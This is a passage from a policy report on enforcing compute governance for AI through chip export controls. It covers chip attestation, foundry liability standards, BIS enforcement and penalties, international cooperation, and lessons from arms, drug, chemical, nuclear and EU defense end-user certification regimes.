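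The privacy objection mostly concerns trade secrets. A record showing that a laboratory has just begun using 100,000 chips would be valuable to its competitors. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing and using techniques that reveal as little as possible. For example, a chip could report only that it was in a permitted country, or that a training run had crossed a threshold. However, giving regulators less information also makes them easier to mislead.

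Ansari expects many countries to find remote controls on chips unacceptable because they would give the United States political leverage. Sharing the controls among several governments might help, but nobody has worked out the details. Supporters have a stronger case for location checks alone. The July 2025 draft filed with the House Rules Committee argues that detecting smuggling would allow more flexible export controls and larger, faster shipments to partner countries. A Malaysian university, for example, might accept a location check if it no longer had to wait for a license.

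### Evidence that a developer followed safety rules

Attestation might eventually provide some evidence of how carefully a developer tests its models, which a regulator can't learn from a chip's location or its owner's identity. Suppose a regulator required Alder to test each new model for its ability to help people make biological weapons. Alder could run the test in a protected part of the chip, which would sign a record containing the score and fingerprints of the model and the test program. The regulator could then check that Alder released the same model it had tested, without seeing the weights.

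A related idea is to verify how a developer trained a model. The developer would save copies of the weights at intervals during training, and the chips would record fingerprints of them so that nobody could fake the copies later. An inspector would repeat a short stretch of the training from one saved copy and check that the result matched the next saved copy. This could confirm which data the developer used and how much computation the training needed.

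Both ideas need more research. Ansari reports that Nvidia's protected computing did not yet work across multiple chips, while frontier training uses thousands of chips. To repeat the training, the inspector would also need a computer that both sides trusted.

Even a perfect record would show only that Alder had run a particular test and what the score was, not whether the test was any good or whether Alder had trained the model to pass it. Records from the chips also wouldn't reveal that hundreds of contractors can copy Alder's unreleased weights. An auditor would have to check who has access to the servers where Alder stores them.

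## Enforcing the duty across borders

When an inspection or a tip reveals that chips have reached a developer barred from having them, the regulator has to decide whom to penalize. The seller that lied is the obvious target, but it may be a shell company with no money, in a country that won't cooperate. The foundry is rich and easy to find, so governments may be tempted to hold it responsible for violations it could not have known about.

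The model clause for compliant developers would penalize whoever supplied chips or rented computing power to the developer. Foundries usually supply chip designers rather than developers, so the clause wouldn't normally apply to them. A compliant-foundry rule would need to create a separate duty and define when a foundry has breached it.

### Three standards of liability

Larch, a hypothetical chip design company in Taiwan, is two years old and has ordered 200,000 advanced dies from TSMC, supposedly for warehouse robots. The dies end up in servers that an unregistered developer uses to train a model.

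Under strict liability, TSMC would owe a penalty however carefully it had checked Larch. It would have reason to ask about everything, even after delivery, but the answers would be of limited help. Bloomberg's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips* (2025) quotes TSMC's annual report as saying that the company's role "inherently limits its visibility" of who uses the final products. TSMC would therefore also demand that customers reimburse it for any penalty. That would work well with Nvidia, which can afford to pay and can check its own buyers. Larch's promise would be worthless once its owners had disappeared, so TSMC would probably turn Larch away even if it was honest.

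Under a knowledge standard, TSMC would be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, where the dies were going. This gives it a reason to avoid asking optional questions, since its legal risk is much lower if it never asks. For example, if it requested Larch's sales figures and they looked odd, it would have to investigate or refuse the order, and a prosecutor could later cite the figures against it.

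A safe harbor would protect TSMC if it had completed a set list of checks, even if Larch had deceived it. TSMC would ask every question on the list but have little reason to ask others. The foundry due diligence rule works somewhat like this, although a foundry remains answerable for what it actually knows. TSMC already collects some of the information such a list might require. Its annual report for 2025 describes a policy called "No ECCN, No Shipment", which requires customers to state the end use and export classification of their products. A front company could easily provide both, so a useful list would include evidence that is hard to fake, such as finished products that TSMC could buy and open.

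US law already mixes these standards. BIS can generally impose a civil penalty for an unlicensed shipment without proving that the exporter knew it was illegal. But many end-use controls require knowledge, and criminal convictions require willful conduct. The November 2026 rule requires foreign foundries to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on indirect Chinese ownership. A foundry can't be sure its diligence is robust enough, so a list of checks would be fairer.

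Foundries also need time to learn the list. BIS announced the November rule three days before it took effect. Johnson (2026) explains in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the "interim final" form let BIS skip much of the usual rulemaking process. Under strict liability, an honest mistake in the first week would be a violation.

Unclear law weakens all three standards. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that the foundry rule had lost its force when BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. In an August letter, the House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote that, to its knowledge, foundries including TSMC had kept following the foundry rule, but warned that a foundry could use the ambiguity as a defense in a future enforcement action. The November rule settled much of this for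 new shipments, but it can't remove that defense for earlier ones.

The best rule probably combines strict liability for facts in the foundry's own records with a safe harbor for vetting the designer. A foundry that actually knew about a diversion, or falsified its checks, should lose the safe harbor.

### Maximum penalties and actual cases

The maximum civil penalty is about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, according to *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, testimony by the head of BIS's enforcement arm (Peters, 2026). Under the Export Control Reform Act, criminal fines can reach $1 million per violation, and individuals can go to prison for up to 20 years. BIS can also bar a company from receiving or handling items under its jurisdiction.

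Peters told Congress that the civil maximum is too low to deter violations. The flat amount is certainly trivial for a chip company, but it matters only for small shipments. For a large wafer order, the important number is the multiple of the order's value, and BIS has often settled for much less than twice the value:

| Company and year | Value of the transactions | Penalty | Penalty as a share of value |
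|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, 2023 | $1.1 billion | $300 million | 27% |
| GlobalFoundries, 2024 | $17.1 million | $0.5 million | 3% |
| Applied Materials, 2026 | About $126 million | $252 million | 200% |
| Bosch, 2026 | $72 million | $36 million | 50% |

GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, is the only one of the four that BIS penalized for shipping wafers. BIS announced in November 2024 that the company had made 74 shipments without a license to SJ Semiconductor, a Chinese packaging company affiliated with SMIC, China's largest foundry. SJ Semiconductor had been on the Entity List since December 2020. It was packaging chips for one of GlobalFoundries' customers, and a data-entry error kept the foundry's screening software from treating it as a party to the transactions. GlobalFoundries reported the violations itself and cooperated, which helps explain the small penalty.

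This case illustrates strict liability for facts within a foundry's control. GlobalFoundries knew where it was sending the wafers and could have checked the recipient's name against a public list. The low penalty encourages other foundries to report their mistakes, which BIS might otherwise never discover.

The other cases involve different products. Seagate sold hard disk drives to Huawei (Claims Journal, 2025). *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in 'illicit' sales* (Morales, 2026) reports that Bosch also sold controlled goods and software to Huawei between 2020 and 2024. Applied Materials paid the statutory maximum over chipmaking equipment that went to SMIC, so the transactions must have been worth about half the penalty. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) concludes that assembling American modules in a third country does not by itself free the finished machine from US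 export law.

A smaller case comes closest to enforcing a duty to watch what happens after delivery. According to Peters, BIS fined Exyte Management $1.5 million for failing to prevent transfers within a country to companies on the Entity List.

BIS has been investigating TSMC over the dies it made for Sophgo. TSMC says in its 2024 annual report that it has cooperated with the US and Taiwanese authorities since October 2024. *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* (Cao, 2025) cites a Reuters report that TSMC might have to pay at least $1 billion to settle. That figure fits the civil maximum of twice the transaction value, since the House committee valued Sophgo's wafers at roughly $500 million in its August 2026 letter.

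According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*, the US government had taken no official action against TSMC as of April 2025. That still seems to be true, because the August 2026 letter calls the penalty "potential" and BIS does not appear to have announced a settlement since then. In an earlier letter (2025), the House Select Committee on China praised the Commerce Department for holding TSMC accountable, but its only source was the Reuters report of a possible fine. BIS generally has five years to bring a civil case, so it could still act on deliveries from 2023 and 2024.

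Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, testified in *FY27 BIS Budget* that penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But the increase is much smaller measured from 2023, when Seagate alone accounted for $300 million.

### When a fine deters

Suppose a foundry receives an order worth $500 million, on which it would make a profit of $250 million. The maximum civil fine is $1 billion. If the foundry knew that the customer was a front and cared only about money, it would accept the order whenever:

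chance of being fined × fine < profit

If BIS imposed the maximum fine, the order would be worth accepting as long as the chance of being fined was below 25 percent. If BIS settled for half the order's value, as it did with Bosch, the fine would only equal the profit, so it would not deter the foundry unless detection were certain. If the fine were 27 percent of the order's value, as with Seagate, the foundry would profit even if BIS caught it every time.

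Foundries are probably careless more often than they are crooked. So suppose instead that the foundry doesn't know whether the customer is honest. Two percent of such customers are fronts, and a thorough check costs $1 million and exposes 60 percent of them. If a front gets through, there is a 30 percent chance that BIS will discover it and impose the maximum fine. The foundry's average cost per order is then:

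| Choice and standard | Expected fine | Profit lost on refused orders | Cost of check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check, strict liability | $6.0 million | 0 | 0 | $6.0 million |
| Check, strict liability | $2.4 million | $3.0 million | $1.0 million | $6.4 million |
| No check, knowledge standard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No check, safe harbor available | $6.0 million | 0 | 0 | $6.0 million |
| Check, safe harbor available | 0 | $3.0 million | $1.0 million | $4.0 million |

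The knowledge row assumes the foundry saw no warning signs, and the safe harbor rows assume strict liability for a foundry that skips the check.

Under strict liability, even the maximum fine doesn't quite make checking worthwhile, because a foundry that checks is still fined for the front companies it misses. The safe harbor removes those fines, which makes checking $2 million cheaper than not checking. Under the knowledge standard, the foundry's cheapest option is not to check.

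These numbers are invented, and small changes can reverse the result for strict liability. Checking would be profitable if the chance of a fine were 40 percent instead of 30, or if the maximum fine were three times the order's value. It would also be profitable if the foundry's plants were full, because the foundry would lose little by refusing a suspicious order if it could sell the same capacity to someone else. TSMC, whose advanced production is in heavy demand, therefore has a stronger incentive to check than a competitor with idle machines.

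The calculation also leaves out the threat of losing access to US-derived tools, which would ruin any advanced foundry. But that threat is hardly credible against TSMC, because Nvidia, Apple and most of the American AI industry depend on it. A $1 billion fine is credible but small next to TSMC's yearly revenue of more than $100 billion.

### What BIS can check

The chance of a fine depends largely on how many people BIS has looking for violations. BIS's total budget for fiscal year 2026 is $235 million, and it has requested $450 million for 2027, according to Mondaq. Kessler testified that the enforcement unit has $122 million and 299 positions, and has requested $301 million and 669 positions. It has 25 officials stationed abroad and wants 65.

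Kessler conceded that the unit has more cases and leads than it can handle. More money would help, but the congressional audit office, GAO (2025), has also recommended better workforce planning and information sharing at BIS.

In an end-use check, an officer visits a foreign company to confirm that it has the goods and is using them as it promised. A legislative proposal filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) reports that BIS's export control officers carried out more than 1,400 checks in 60 countries in fiscal year 2024, and that BIS had 11 of these officers in foreign regions as of 2025. (Kessler's count of 25 may include officials in other jobs or newer hires.) If 11 officers did all the checks, each completed about 127, or roughly one every two working days. They are responsible for all dual-use products, including machine tools and aircraft parts as well as chips.

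The number of checks measures effort, but the number that found missing goods or a false address would better indicate whether BIS visits the right companies.

BIS's limited staff is another argument for starting at the foundry. Visiting all 33 approved chip designers and the 75 or so companies that BIS expected to apply would take about 110 checks a year, less than 8 percent of the 2024 total. BIS has far too few staff to visit every company that owns advanced chips. Even if it started at the foundry, it would still not visit most of the designers' customers, who are harder to check.

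Officers also need the host government's permission to visit. In China, the Ministry of Commerce arranges the visits and can delay or refuse them. Under a policy BIS adopted in October 2022, if a government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS puts the company on the Unverified List, which restricts shipments to it. After another 60 days, BIS can begin moving the company to the Entity List. China then allowed more checks, and BIS removed a group of Chinese companies from the Unverified List that December. The policy is effective because a Chinese company that wants American goods will press its government to let the officers in. A company that buys from smugglers has no such reason to press its government, and BIS doesn't know where it is.

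Criminal cases can reach some of the people involved. In November 2026 the US Departments of Commerce and Justice reported charges against 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations. But a court can't imprison fugitives, and the authorities have not caught everyone charged over the Super Micro servers.

### Help from other governments

Much of the enforcement would have to take place in countries whose laws differ from US law. In June 2026 Taiwan was considering curbs on AI chip sales to China, but unauthorized exports there were not a crime under Taiwanese law, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026). To prosecute someone who had smuggled chips in breach of US rules, Taiwanese prosecutors would therefore have needed another charge, such as falsifying documents. Taiwan's leaders were uncomfortable about restricting an industry that has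 made the island's stock market the fifth largest in the world.

Taiwan already has some export controls to build on. Its trade regulator has certified TSMC's internal compliance program, and in June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of companies that cannot receive controlled goods without a permit. If Taiwan adopted the same checks as BIS, its inspectors could visit TSMC's offices without raising any question of foreign interference.

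South Korea also licenses exports of strategic goods, but mainly on the basis of lists agreed in international control regimes. The US added ECCN 3A090, the entry for powerful AI chips, on its own. Samsung's caution toward Chinese designers therefore depends largely on American law, and the duty would be weaker if relations between the US and South Korea broke down.

Malaysia's trade ministry announced in July 2025 that companies would need a permit to export or transship powerful US-origin AI chips and would have to give 30 days' notice. Singapore's police joined BIS agents in inspecting the cloud company Megaspeed. After the November rule, Singapore's prime minister said the country could facilitate US checks on AI chip use and would not let anyone circumvent export controls, according to The Straits Times.

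Both countries have much to gain from cooperating, since they are among the five that now face an extra license requirement. BIS has also threatened to put foreign companies involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. But a government has little reason to spend money on enforcement if it expects the restrictions to stay whatever it does.

China, by contrast, warned the United States that it would retaliate over the new restrictions. It can retaliate strongly, in part because it controls much of the world's supply of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. In November 2025 it suspended a set of new controls on rare earths as part of the trade truce in which the United States suspended the 50 percent ownership rule. Chinese companies can also sue in China over losses from foreign sanctions, so TSMC, which has a plant in Nanjing,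 could break one country's law by obeying the other's.

The truce shows that retaliation can get a US export rule suspended regardless of how well the rule works. Conditions on developers' safety practices would be easier to defend if they applied equally to American companies, since China could less easily call them an attempt to hold back its industry. China might still retaliate if its developers had no realistic way to qualify.

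### Foundries outside the rules

A developer that can't get chips from TSMC or Samsung might turn to SMIC. On paper, US law applies to SMIC too because its plants contain American equipment, but BIS can't inspect its production lines. In May 2025, BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend processors anywhere risked violating US export controls. That warning mostly affects buyers outside China that have business in the United States to lose.

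SMIC can make 7-nanometer chips. In December 2025, TechInsights, the firm that found TSMC's die in Huawei's processor, reported that SMIC had made a Huawei phone processor on a somewhat better process. That process still packs transistors less densely than the 5-nanometer processes TSMC and Samsung introduced in 2020. SMIC lacks the extreme ultraviolet machines its rivals use, so it must print fine patterns in several passes with older equipment, which is slower and tends to ruin more dies.

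Estimates of how many AI chips Huawei can make vary widely. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year. By December, White House officials were using an estimate that Huawei would be able to make "a few million" of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, according to press reports cited in the House committee's 2025 letter. Representative John Moolenaar, who wrote the letter, doubted that China could make the chip at scale, because the ones TechInsights had opened contained dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. He also cited a Wall Street Journal report that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity to give priority to Huawei.

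Both sides had a stake in the argument. The White House was defending its decision to sell H200s to China, which looks more sensible if Huawei is already a strong competitor, and Moolenaar opposed the sales. The rationing is better evidence than either side's forecast, since governments rarely ration what is plentiful. But it dates from late 2025, and SMIC has had a year to expand since. The Dutch company ASML also reportedly plans to start shipping another of its older-type lithography models to China around the end of 2026.

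Chip quality matters as well as volume. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 outperforms a comparable Nvidia system but uses more than five times as many chips. A country with plenty of electricity can tolerate the inefficiency, but it still needs the extra working dies, which SMIC has trouble making.

The November rule could bring SMIC more customers because it also affects chips for phones, televisions and cars (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*). SMIC has made 14-nanometer chips since 2019, and Chinese designers of harmless products now have a reason to switch to it. Their orders would compete with AI chips for scarce capacity in the short run, but over several years their money would help SMIC expand.

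### Whether controls on hardware are futile

*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) argues that Chinese laboratories can get around hardware controls by stockpiling, smuggling and renting chips, and by writing better software. Its main example is Hunyuan-Large, a language model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. Tencent trained the model on Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that US rules then allowed into China. The company split the model's working data across many chips, used lower-precision numbers to speed up the arithmetic, and activated only part of the model for each piece of text.

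The example does not establish the claim in the paper's subtitle that the controls are futile. Tencent used a chip that was legal to sell, which shows that the threshold was too loose for its purpose. The paper also compares Hunyuan-Large only with other models whose weights anyone could download, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, and not with the best private ones. Efficient software helps developers with plenty of chips too. If everyone has equally good software, a developer with a tenth as much computing power would still be about two years behind at the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cite.

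Events since then have strengthened the argument in some ways. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of chips into China, and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 has shown real hacking ability. If the aim is to prevent anyone outside the system from building a dangerous model, chip controls can at best delay them.

But people's behavior suggests that the controls still have an effect. Some Chinese designers reportedly kept using TSMC's 7-nanometer process until the November rule, which they would have had little reason to do if SMIC could serve them equally well. Smugglers also risk long prison sentences to get Nvidia servers into China, and they would be unlikely to do so if the chips had a good domestic substitute.

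Partial coverage may be enough to enforce a rule about developers' conduct across much of the industry. Alder, the invented American laboratory, could not replace its 150,000 H100s with Huawei processors without rewriting much of its software, waiting for SMIC's scarce output and risking penalties at home. It would almost certainly fix its security instead. A laboratory in Shenzhen that already trains on Huawei processors would lose nothing by ignoring the rule. Companies in places like the Gulf states and Southeast Asia fall in between, because they could buy from either side if China had chips to spare. They will accept safety conditions only while complying is easier than switching to Chinese chips, and switching will get easier as SMIC improves.

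## Lessons from existing end-user certification regimes

For decades, governments have made sales of dangerous goods depend on the buyer. They have systems for approving buyers of arms, controlled medicines, certain chemicals, nuclear supplies, and defense products sold within the European Union. Some of these systems produce little more than paperwork, while others involve checks for as long as the buyer has the goods.

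### Arms

A company that wants to export weapons usually has to give its own government an end-user certificate from the importing government. The certificate names the recipient and the intended use, and normally includes a promise not to pass the weapons on without permission. Private buyers write their own statements, which their governments should confirm.

Small Arms Survey's *Who's Buying?* (2008) describes three kinds of illicit end-user certificate. Some are forgeries. Others are real forms signed by a corrupt official who won't vouch for them later. In the rarest cases, the official also reassures any exporting government that asks. A signature alone cost as little as $200 in Rwanda and $2,000 in Chad, while a signature with that reassurance could cost a percentage of the deal. Exporting governments could have exposed most of these documents by calling the importing country, but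 they often didn't. A Polish official approved a sale to the "People's Democratic Republic of Yemen" two years after that country ceased to exist, and the weapons went to Croatia.

*The Arms Trade Treaty* (Domit, Stohl and colleagues, 2025) reports on 75 documents that Conflict Armament Research, a group that traces weapons found in war zones, had linked to diverted arms. Only 35 clearly named the exporting company, and nearly half of the certificates had no unique reference number. Almost all included a promise not to re-export the weapons, but in 19 different wordings. The sample shows how little information some exporting governments would accept, but not how often certificates fail, because every document came from a transfer in which arms were diverted.

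Weapons can be diverted even when the end-user certificate is authentic, so checking for forgery is not enough. In December 2015, Bulgaria exported an anti-tank missile to the United States, which had certified that it would be the end user. Investigators found the missile's tube in Ramadi, Iraq, 68 days later. Conflict Armament Research concluded that the United States and Saudi Arabia had passed on imported weapons, seemingly to Syrian opposition forces, without the original exporters' permission, and that Islamic State had then obtained some of them. GRIP (2019), a Belgian peace research institute, reports that Conflict Armament Research had documented more than 11,093 cases of diversion in 23 countries since 2011.

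Switzerland changed its system after a similar failure. In 2003 it exported over 225,000 grenades to a Middle Eastern country that had promised not to re-export them. The next year that country donated some of them to another country in the region, which lost them. Investigators documented a Swiss grenade of the same kind in Syria in 2021. The Swiss form had not made clear that "re-export" included gifts, and Switzerland rewrote it in 2012. Since 2013, Swiss officials have systematically visited recipients to compare the weapons' serial numbers with the delivery lists. For riskier destinations, the importing government must agree to these visits before the sale.

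Through its Blue Lantern program, the United States checks weapons sales that American companies make directly to foreign buyers. The Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2026) explains that the State Department starts checks before it grants a license, while embassy staff usually do the checks after delivery. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the department started more than 390 checks in fiscal year 2025. It licensed $226.8 billion of these sales that year, or roughly $580 million for each check.

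Of the more than 350 cases that the department closed, 27 percent were unfavorable, down from more than a third the year before. The most common cause was a refusal to cooperate, which accounted for 55 cases. In nine cases, officials could not confirm that the foreign party existed. The failure rate for all exports is probably lower, because the department uses a watch list of about 295,000 names to pick cases. A buyer with an unfavorable finding can lose its license or be put on the watch list.

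Governments are more reluctant to punish each other. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), which covers weapons provided by the US government, found that the Defense Department was tracking 158 possible violations. The State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019. GAO examined 12 incidents and found that US officials had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the countries involved while the investigations were open. Inspectors mostly count missiles and check locks, and an earlier GAO review found that the monitoring was not designed to detect whether recipients used weapons for unauthorized purposes.

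More inspectors improve monitoring. The Intercept (2025) reports that tracking of sensitive American weapons in Ukraine improved considerably after the United States added staff and expanded its checks.

### Controlled medicines

The US system for controlled medicines is the closest existing match to the compliant foundry model because it requires every seller to check its buyer. Manufacturers, distributors and pharmacies must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). They may supply only other registered businesses and practitioners, except when a pharmacy fills a patient's prescription.

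The regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, requires a seller that doesn't know whether a customer is registered to make a good-faith inquiry with DEA or a state agency. Sellers must also run a system for detecting suspicious orders, such as unusually large or frequent ones, and report them. The U.S. Code's *Suspicious Orders* (2023) contains the same duty, which Congress added in 2018.

The first part is easy to follow, but it did little to stop the opioid crisis. Pharmacies that sold enormous quantities of painkillers generally passed because they were registered. Stopping them therefore depended on the second part, which Pharmaceutical Commerce's *DEA's manufacturer and distributor data-collection requirements are changing* calls vague. That part dates from 1971, and DEA confirms that neither the law nor its regulations set numerical limits on orders or require sellers to set any. Each distributor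 had to decide for itself which orders were unusual, and it risked losing a sale each time it found one.

McKesson, one of the largest drug distributors, settled with the Justice Department in 2008 and agreed to monitor its orders. According to *Area of Government Interest*, the department alleged that McKesson had still not fully set up the monitoring by 2013. In 2017 the company paid $150 million, less than a tenth of a percent of its annual revenue of close to $200 billion, and stopped distributing controlled substances from its centers in four states for several years. The suspension is a more useful model for chips than the payment because it affected the business that caused the problem.

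DEA can also revoke a distributor's registration. In a decision published in the Federal Register (2023), it concluded that Morris & Dickson had not shown that it could still be trusted with its registrations. The company was accused of failing to report thousands of unusually large opioid orders.

DEA had much of the evidence, because manufacturers and distributors had to report their opioid sales to a database it kept. When a court made part of this database public in 2019, The Washington Post reported that companies had distributed about 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills between 2006 and 2012. But each distributor saw only its own sales, so a pharmacy could buy from several distributors without looking unusual to any of them. In 2018 Congress required DEA to tell distributors how many other companies supplied each pharmacy and how much it was buying in total.

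The rules can also make sellers too cautious. A distributor that fears a large penalty may refuse a pharmacy whose patients badly need the drugs, much as a foundry might drop an honest chip designer. DEA's statement about numerical limits specifically mentions medicines for opioid addiction, presumably because some distributors had been capping orders for them. DEA was still trying to clarify what sellers should do almost 50 years after the original rule, when it proposed *Suspicious Orders of Controlled Substances* (2020).

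### Chemicals

Schedule 3 of the Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals that can be used as weapons or to make them, but that industry also uses in large quantities. Phosgene, for example, was a poison gas in the First World War and is also a raw material for plastics. Countries that have joined the convention can trade these chemicals with each other without an end-use certificate. If the buyer is in a country that hasn't joined, the seller must get a certificate from the buyer's government.

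The US version of the rule is in the eCFR's *Chemical Weapons Convention Requirements*, and its required statements closely follow the treaty text that Acts Online reproduces. The certificate must name the users, uses and quantities, and include a promise that the chemicals won't go to anyone else or serve a prohibited purpose. The exporter must send BIS a copy no later than seven days after shipment, so it may arrive too late for BIS to stop a doubtful sale, although some exports also need a license. The section requires no check after delivery. An exporter that skips the certificate violates the same regulations that cover AI chips, but the section names no penalty for a buyer that breaks its promise.

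Published data on how often buyers break their promises are hard to find, so it is hard to judge how well these certificates work. Governments do collect trade totals. Companies in the Belgian region of Wallonia, for example, must declare their annual imports and exports of Schedule 3 chemicals when these reach 500 kilograms per chemical and country, according to SPW Économie's guide *Schedule 3 products*. Such totals could reveal that one country's exports don't match another's imports, but they don't show who used the chemicals.

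The Chemical Weapons Convention required its members to consider stronger measures by April 2002. The resulting decision by the OPCW, which implements the treaty, began by restating the existing requirement that members obtain end-user certificates for some chemical exports to non-members. Weak checks may be tolerable here because almost every country has joined. The US rule lists certifying agencies in only two places, Israel and Taiwan. A rule for AI chips would cover far more buyers, so it could not rely on certificates being rarely needed. Taiwan's inclusion is encouraging, though, because its agencies can issue certificates under a treaty that its political status prevents it from joining.

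### Nuclear supplies

The nuclear system has the strongest checks of the five. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) document *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016) contains the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 48 member governments include the United States, Russia and China. Members agreed to supply reactors, fuel and other listed items to a country without nuclear weapons only if it lets the IAEA apply safeguards (accounting and inspections) to all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The country must also promise not to make nuclear explosives, and to pass the items on only to recipients that give the same assurances.

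If safeguards covered only imported fuel, a country could run its power plants on that fuel and make weapons from its own uranium. Requiring safeguards on all nuclear material closes this gap. A similar rule for AI chips could require Alder, the invented American laboratory, to open all 150,000 of its existing chips to inspection in order to buy 1,000 new ones. A developer in Malaysia would have to declare any Huawei processors it owned.

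In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 countries, checked more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) often can't account for undeclared nuclear material. In 2024, 137 countries had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them. For 61 others, its conclusion covered only the material they had declared. This narrower conclusion doesn't mean these countries were hiding anything. EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, describes the evaluation of the remaining countries as still in progress.

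Iran shows what happens when a country refuses inspections. The IAEA aims to detect within a month the diversion of one "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for a bomb. Before the US and Israeli attacks of June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*), or about ten significant quantities.

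In January 2026 the IAEA (2026) warned Iran that without declarations and access, the agency could not rule out diversion of the material. Inspectors had still not visited the damaged sites by early June, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026). Later that month, after an interim US-Iran accord, the head of the IAEA insisted that Iran had to allow inspections, but an Iranian deputy minister said there were no plans to do so. The IAEA's system had quickly detected a problem but could not locate the uranium.

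If a country breaks the rules, the suppliers consult each other and consider suspending deliveries. Under the guidelines, a recipient should also let the supplier take back its goods if the IAEA can no longer apply safeguards and the recipient refuses other checks. This would be hard to enforce against an unwilling government, but easier against a company with assets in the supplier's country.

### Defense companies in the European Union

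The EU's certified recipients of defense products are the closest thing to a register of compliant companies. Under Directive 2009/43/EC, a defense company can ask its national government to certify it. The government considers the company's experience and record of obeying export restrictions. The company must describe its compliance program, make a senior executive personally responsible for exports, and commit in writing to respect any conditions on how it uses the goods and where it sends them.

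A certificate lasts at most five years. The government must check at least every three years that the company still qualifies, and can revoke the certificate if it doesn't. Other EU countries must recognize the certificate, and their companies can ship certain products to a certified recipient under a general license instead of applying for a new license each time.

Few companies have wanted certification. When the European Commission evaluated the directive in 2016, only a few dozen of the industry's more than a thousand companies had certificates. The benefits were limited because each country's general licenses covered different products and came with different conditions. Companies that didn't want the paperwork of certification could keep getting their supplies under individual licenses.

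Voluntary certification therefore works only if it makes buying much easier. BIS likewise expected only ten applications to the US program for approving data centers in advance. If large developers had no other way to get chips, a compliant-developer rule would instead bring in many applications at once, and any delay would hold up somebody's data center.

### The regimes compared

The table also includes the validated end users and approved chip designers in US chip rules.

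| Regime | Who is certified | Who certifies | Main promise | Checks after delivery | Cost of a breach | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms certificates | Usually a foreign government or its forces | Importing government | Stated use, no unauthorized re-export | Few, though some exporters visit | Refused licenses, watch list | 27% of closed Blue Lantern cases unfavorable in fiscal 2025 |
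| US controlled medicines | Manufacturers, distributors, pharmacies | DEA | Sell only to registered buyers, report suspicious orders | Sales reports, inspections | Fines, suspension, loss of registration | McKesson paid $150 million in 2017, nine years after an earlier settlement |
| Schedule 3 chemicals | Buyers in countries outside the treaty | Buyer's government | No weapons use, no transfer | None in the US certificate rule | Penalties for a seller without a certificate | Little public data |
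| Nuclear supplies | Countries | Supplier governments, relying on IAEA safeguards | No explosives, safeguards on all material | Inspections, cameras, seals | Suspended supply, return of goods | All material judged peaceful in 75 of 137 countries with both agreements |
| EU defense products | Defense companies | Company's own government | Respect limits on use and export | Review at least every three years | Loss of certificate | A few dozen companies by 2016 |
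| Validated end users | Foreign companies at listed sites | US government committee | Permitted use, no unauthorized transfer | Reports, site visits | Loss of status | Three removed in December 2024 |
| Approved chip designers | Chip designers | US government committee | Accurate information about chips and ownership | Possible visits to premises | Loss of status | 33 on the first list |

The records measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the regimes. A high rate of unfavorable checks may mean that buyers are dishonest or that inspectors are good at choosing whom to visit.

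### How far chips resemble these goods

A certificate that a seller checks only on the day of the sale is a poor fit for chips, because a buyer can use them for years without resupply. By contrast, a pharmacy that loses its registration soon runs out of medicines to sell, and reactors regularly need new fuel. Chips are more like grenades in this respect, and Swiss grenades were still turning up in a war zone 18 years after their export. Chips lose their commercial value much faster than that, but a developer can do a lot with them in three years.

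A bigger difference is that chips can be used remotely. A soldier has to hold a rifle to fire it, and a reactor operator needs the uranium on site, but a developer can rent chips on another continent. Counting chips the way the IAEA counts uranium would therefore reveal theft but not a change in who uses them.

Pharmacies are a better comparison for cloud providers. A pharmacy is registered and holds the stock, but other people use the drugs, and it has to decide whether each customer's prescription is legitimate. A pharmacist can check a prescription against a doctor's registration. A cloud provider has no equivalent document from somebody who has examined the tenant's plans, but a public register of compliant developers would supply one.

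Like chips, Schedule 3 chemicals have many ordinary uses. A factory that makes plastics from phosgene can compare how much it bought with how much plastic it produced, and a large shortfall needs an explanation. Chips can't be checked this way because computing doesn't use them up.

All five regimes are better at checking identity than conduct. An official can check by phone whether a ministry issued a certificate, and a distributor can look up a pharmacy's registration in minutes. It is much harder to establish whether an army used its missiles only for self-defense or whether a pharmacy filled only legitimate prescriptions. The nuclear system partly avoids this difficulty by tracking quantities of material, since a country whose uranium is all accounted for is probably not using it to build a bomb.

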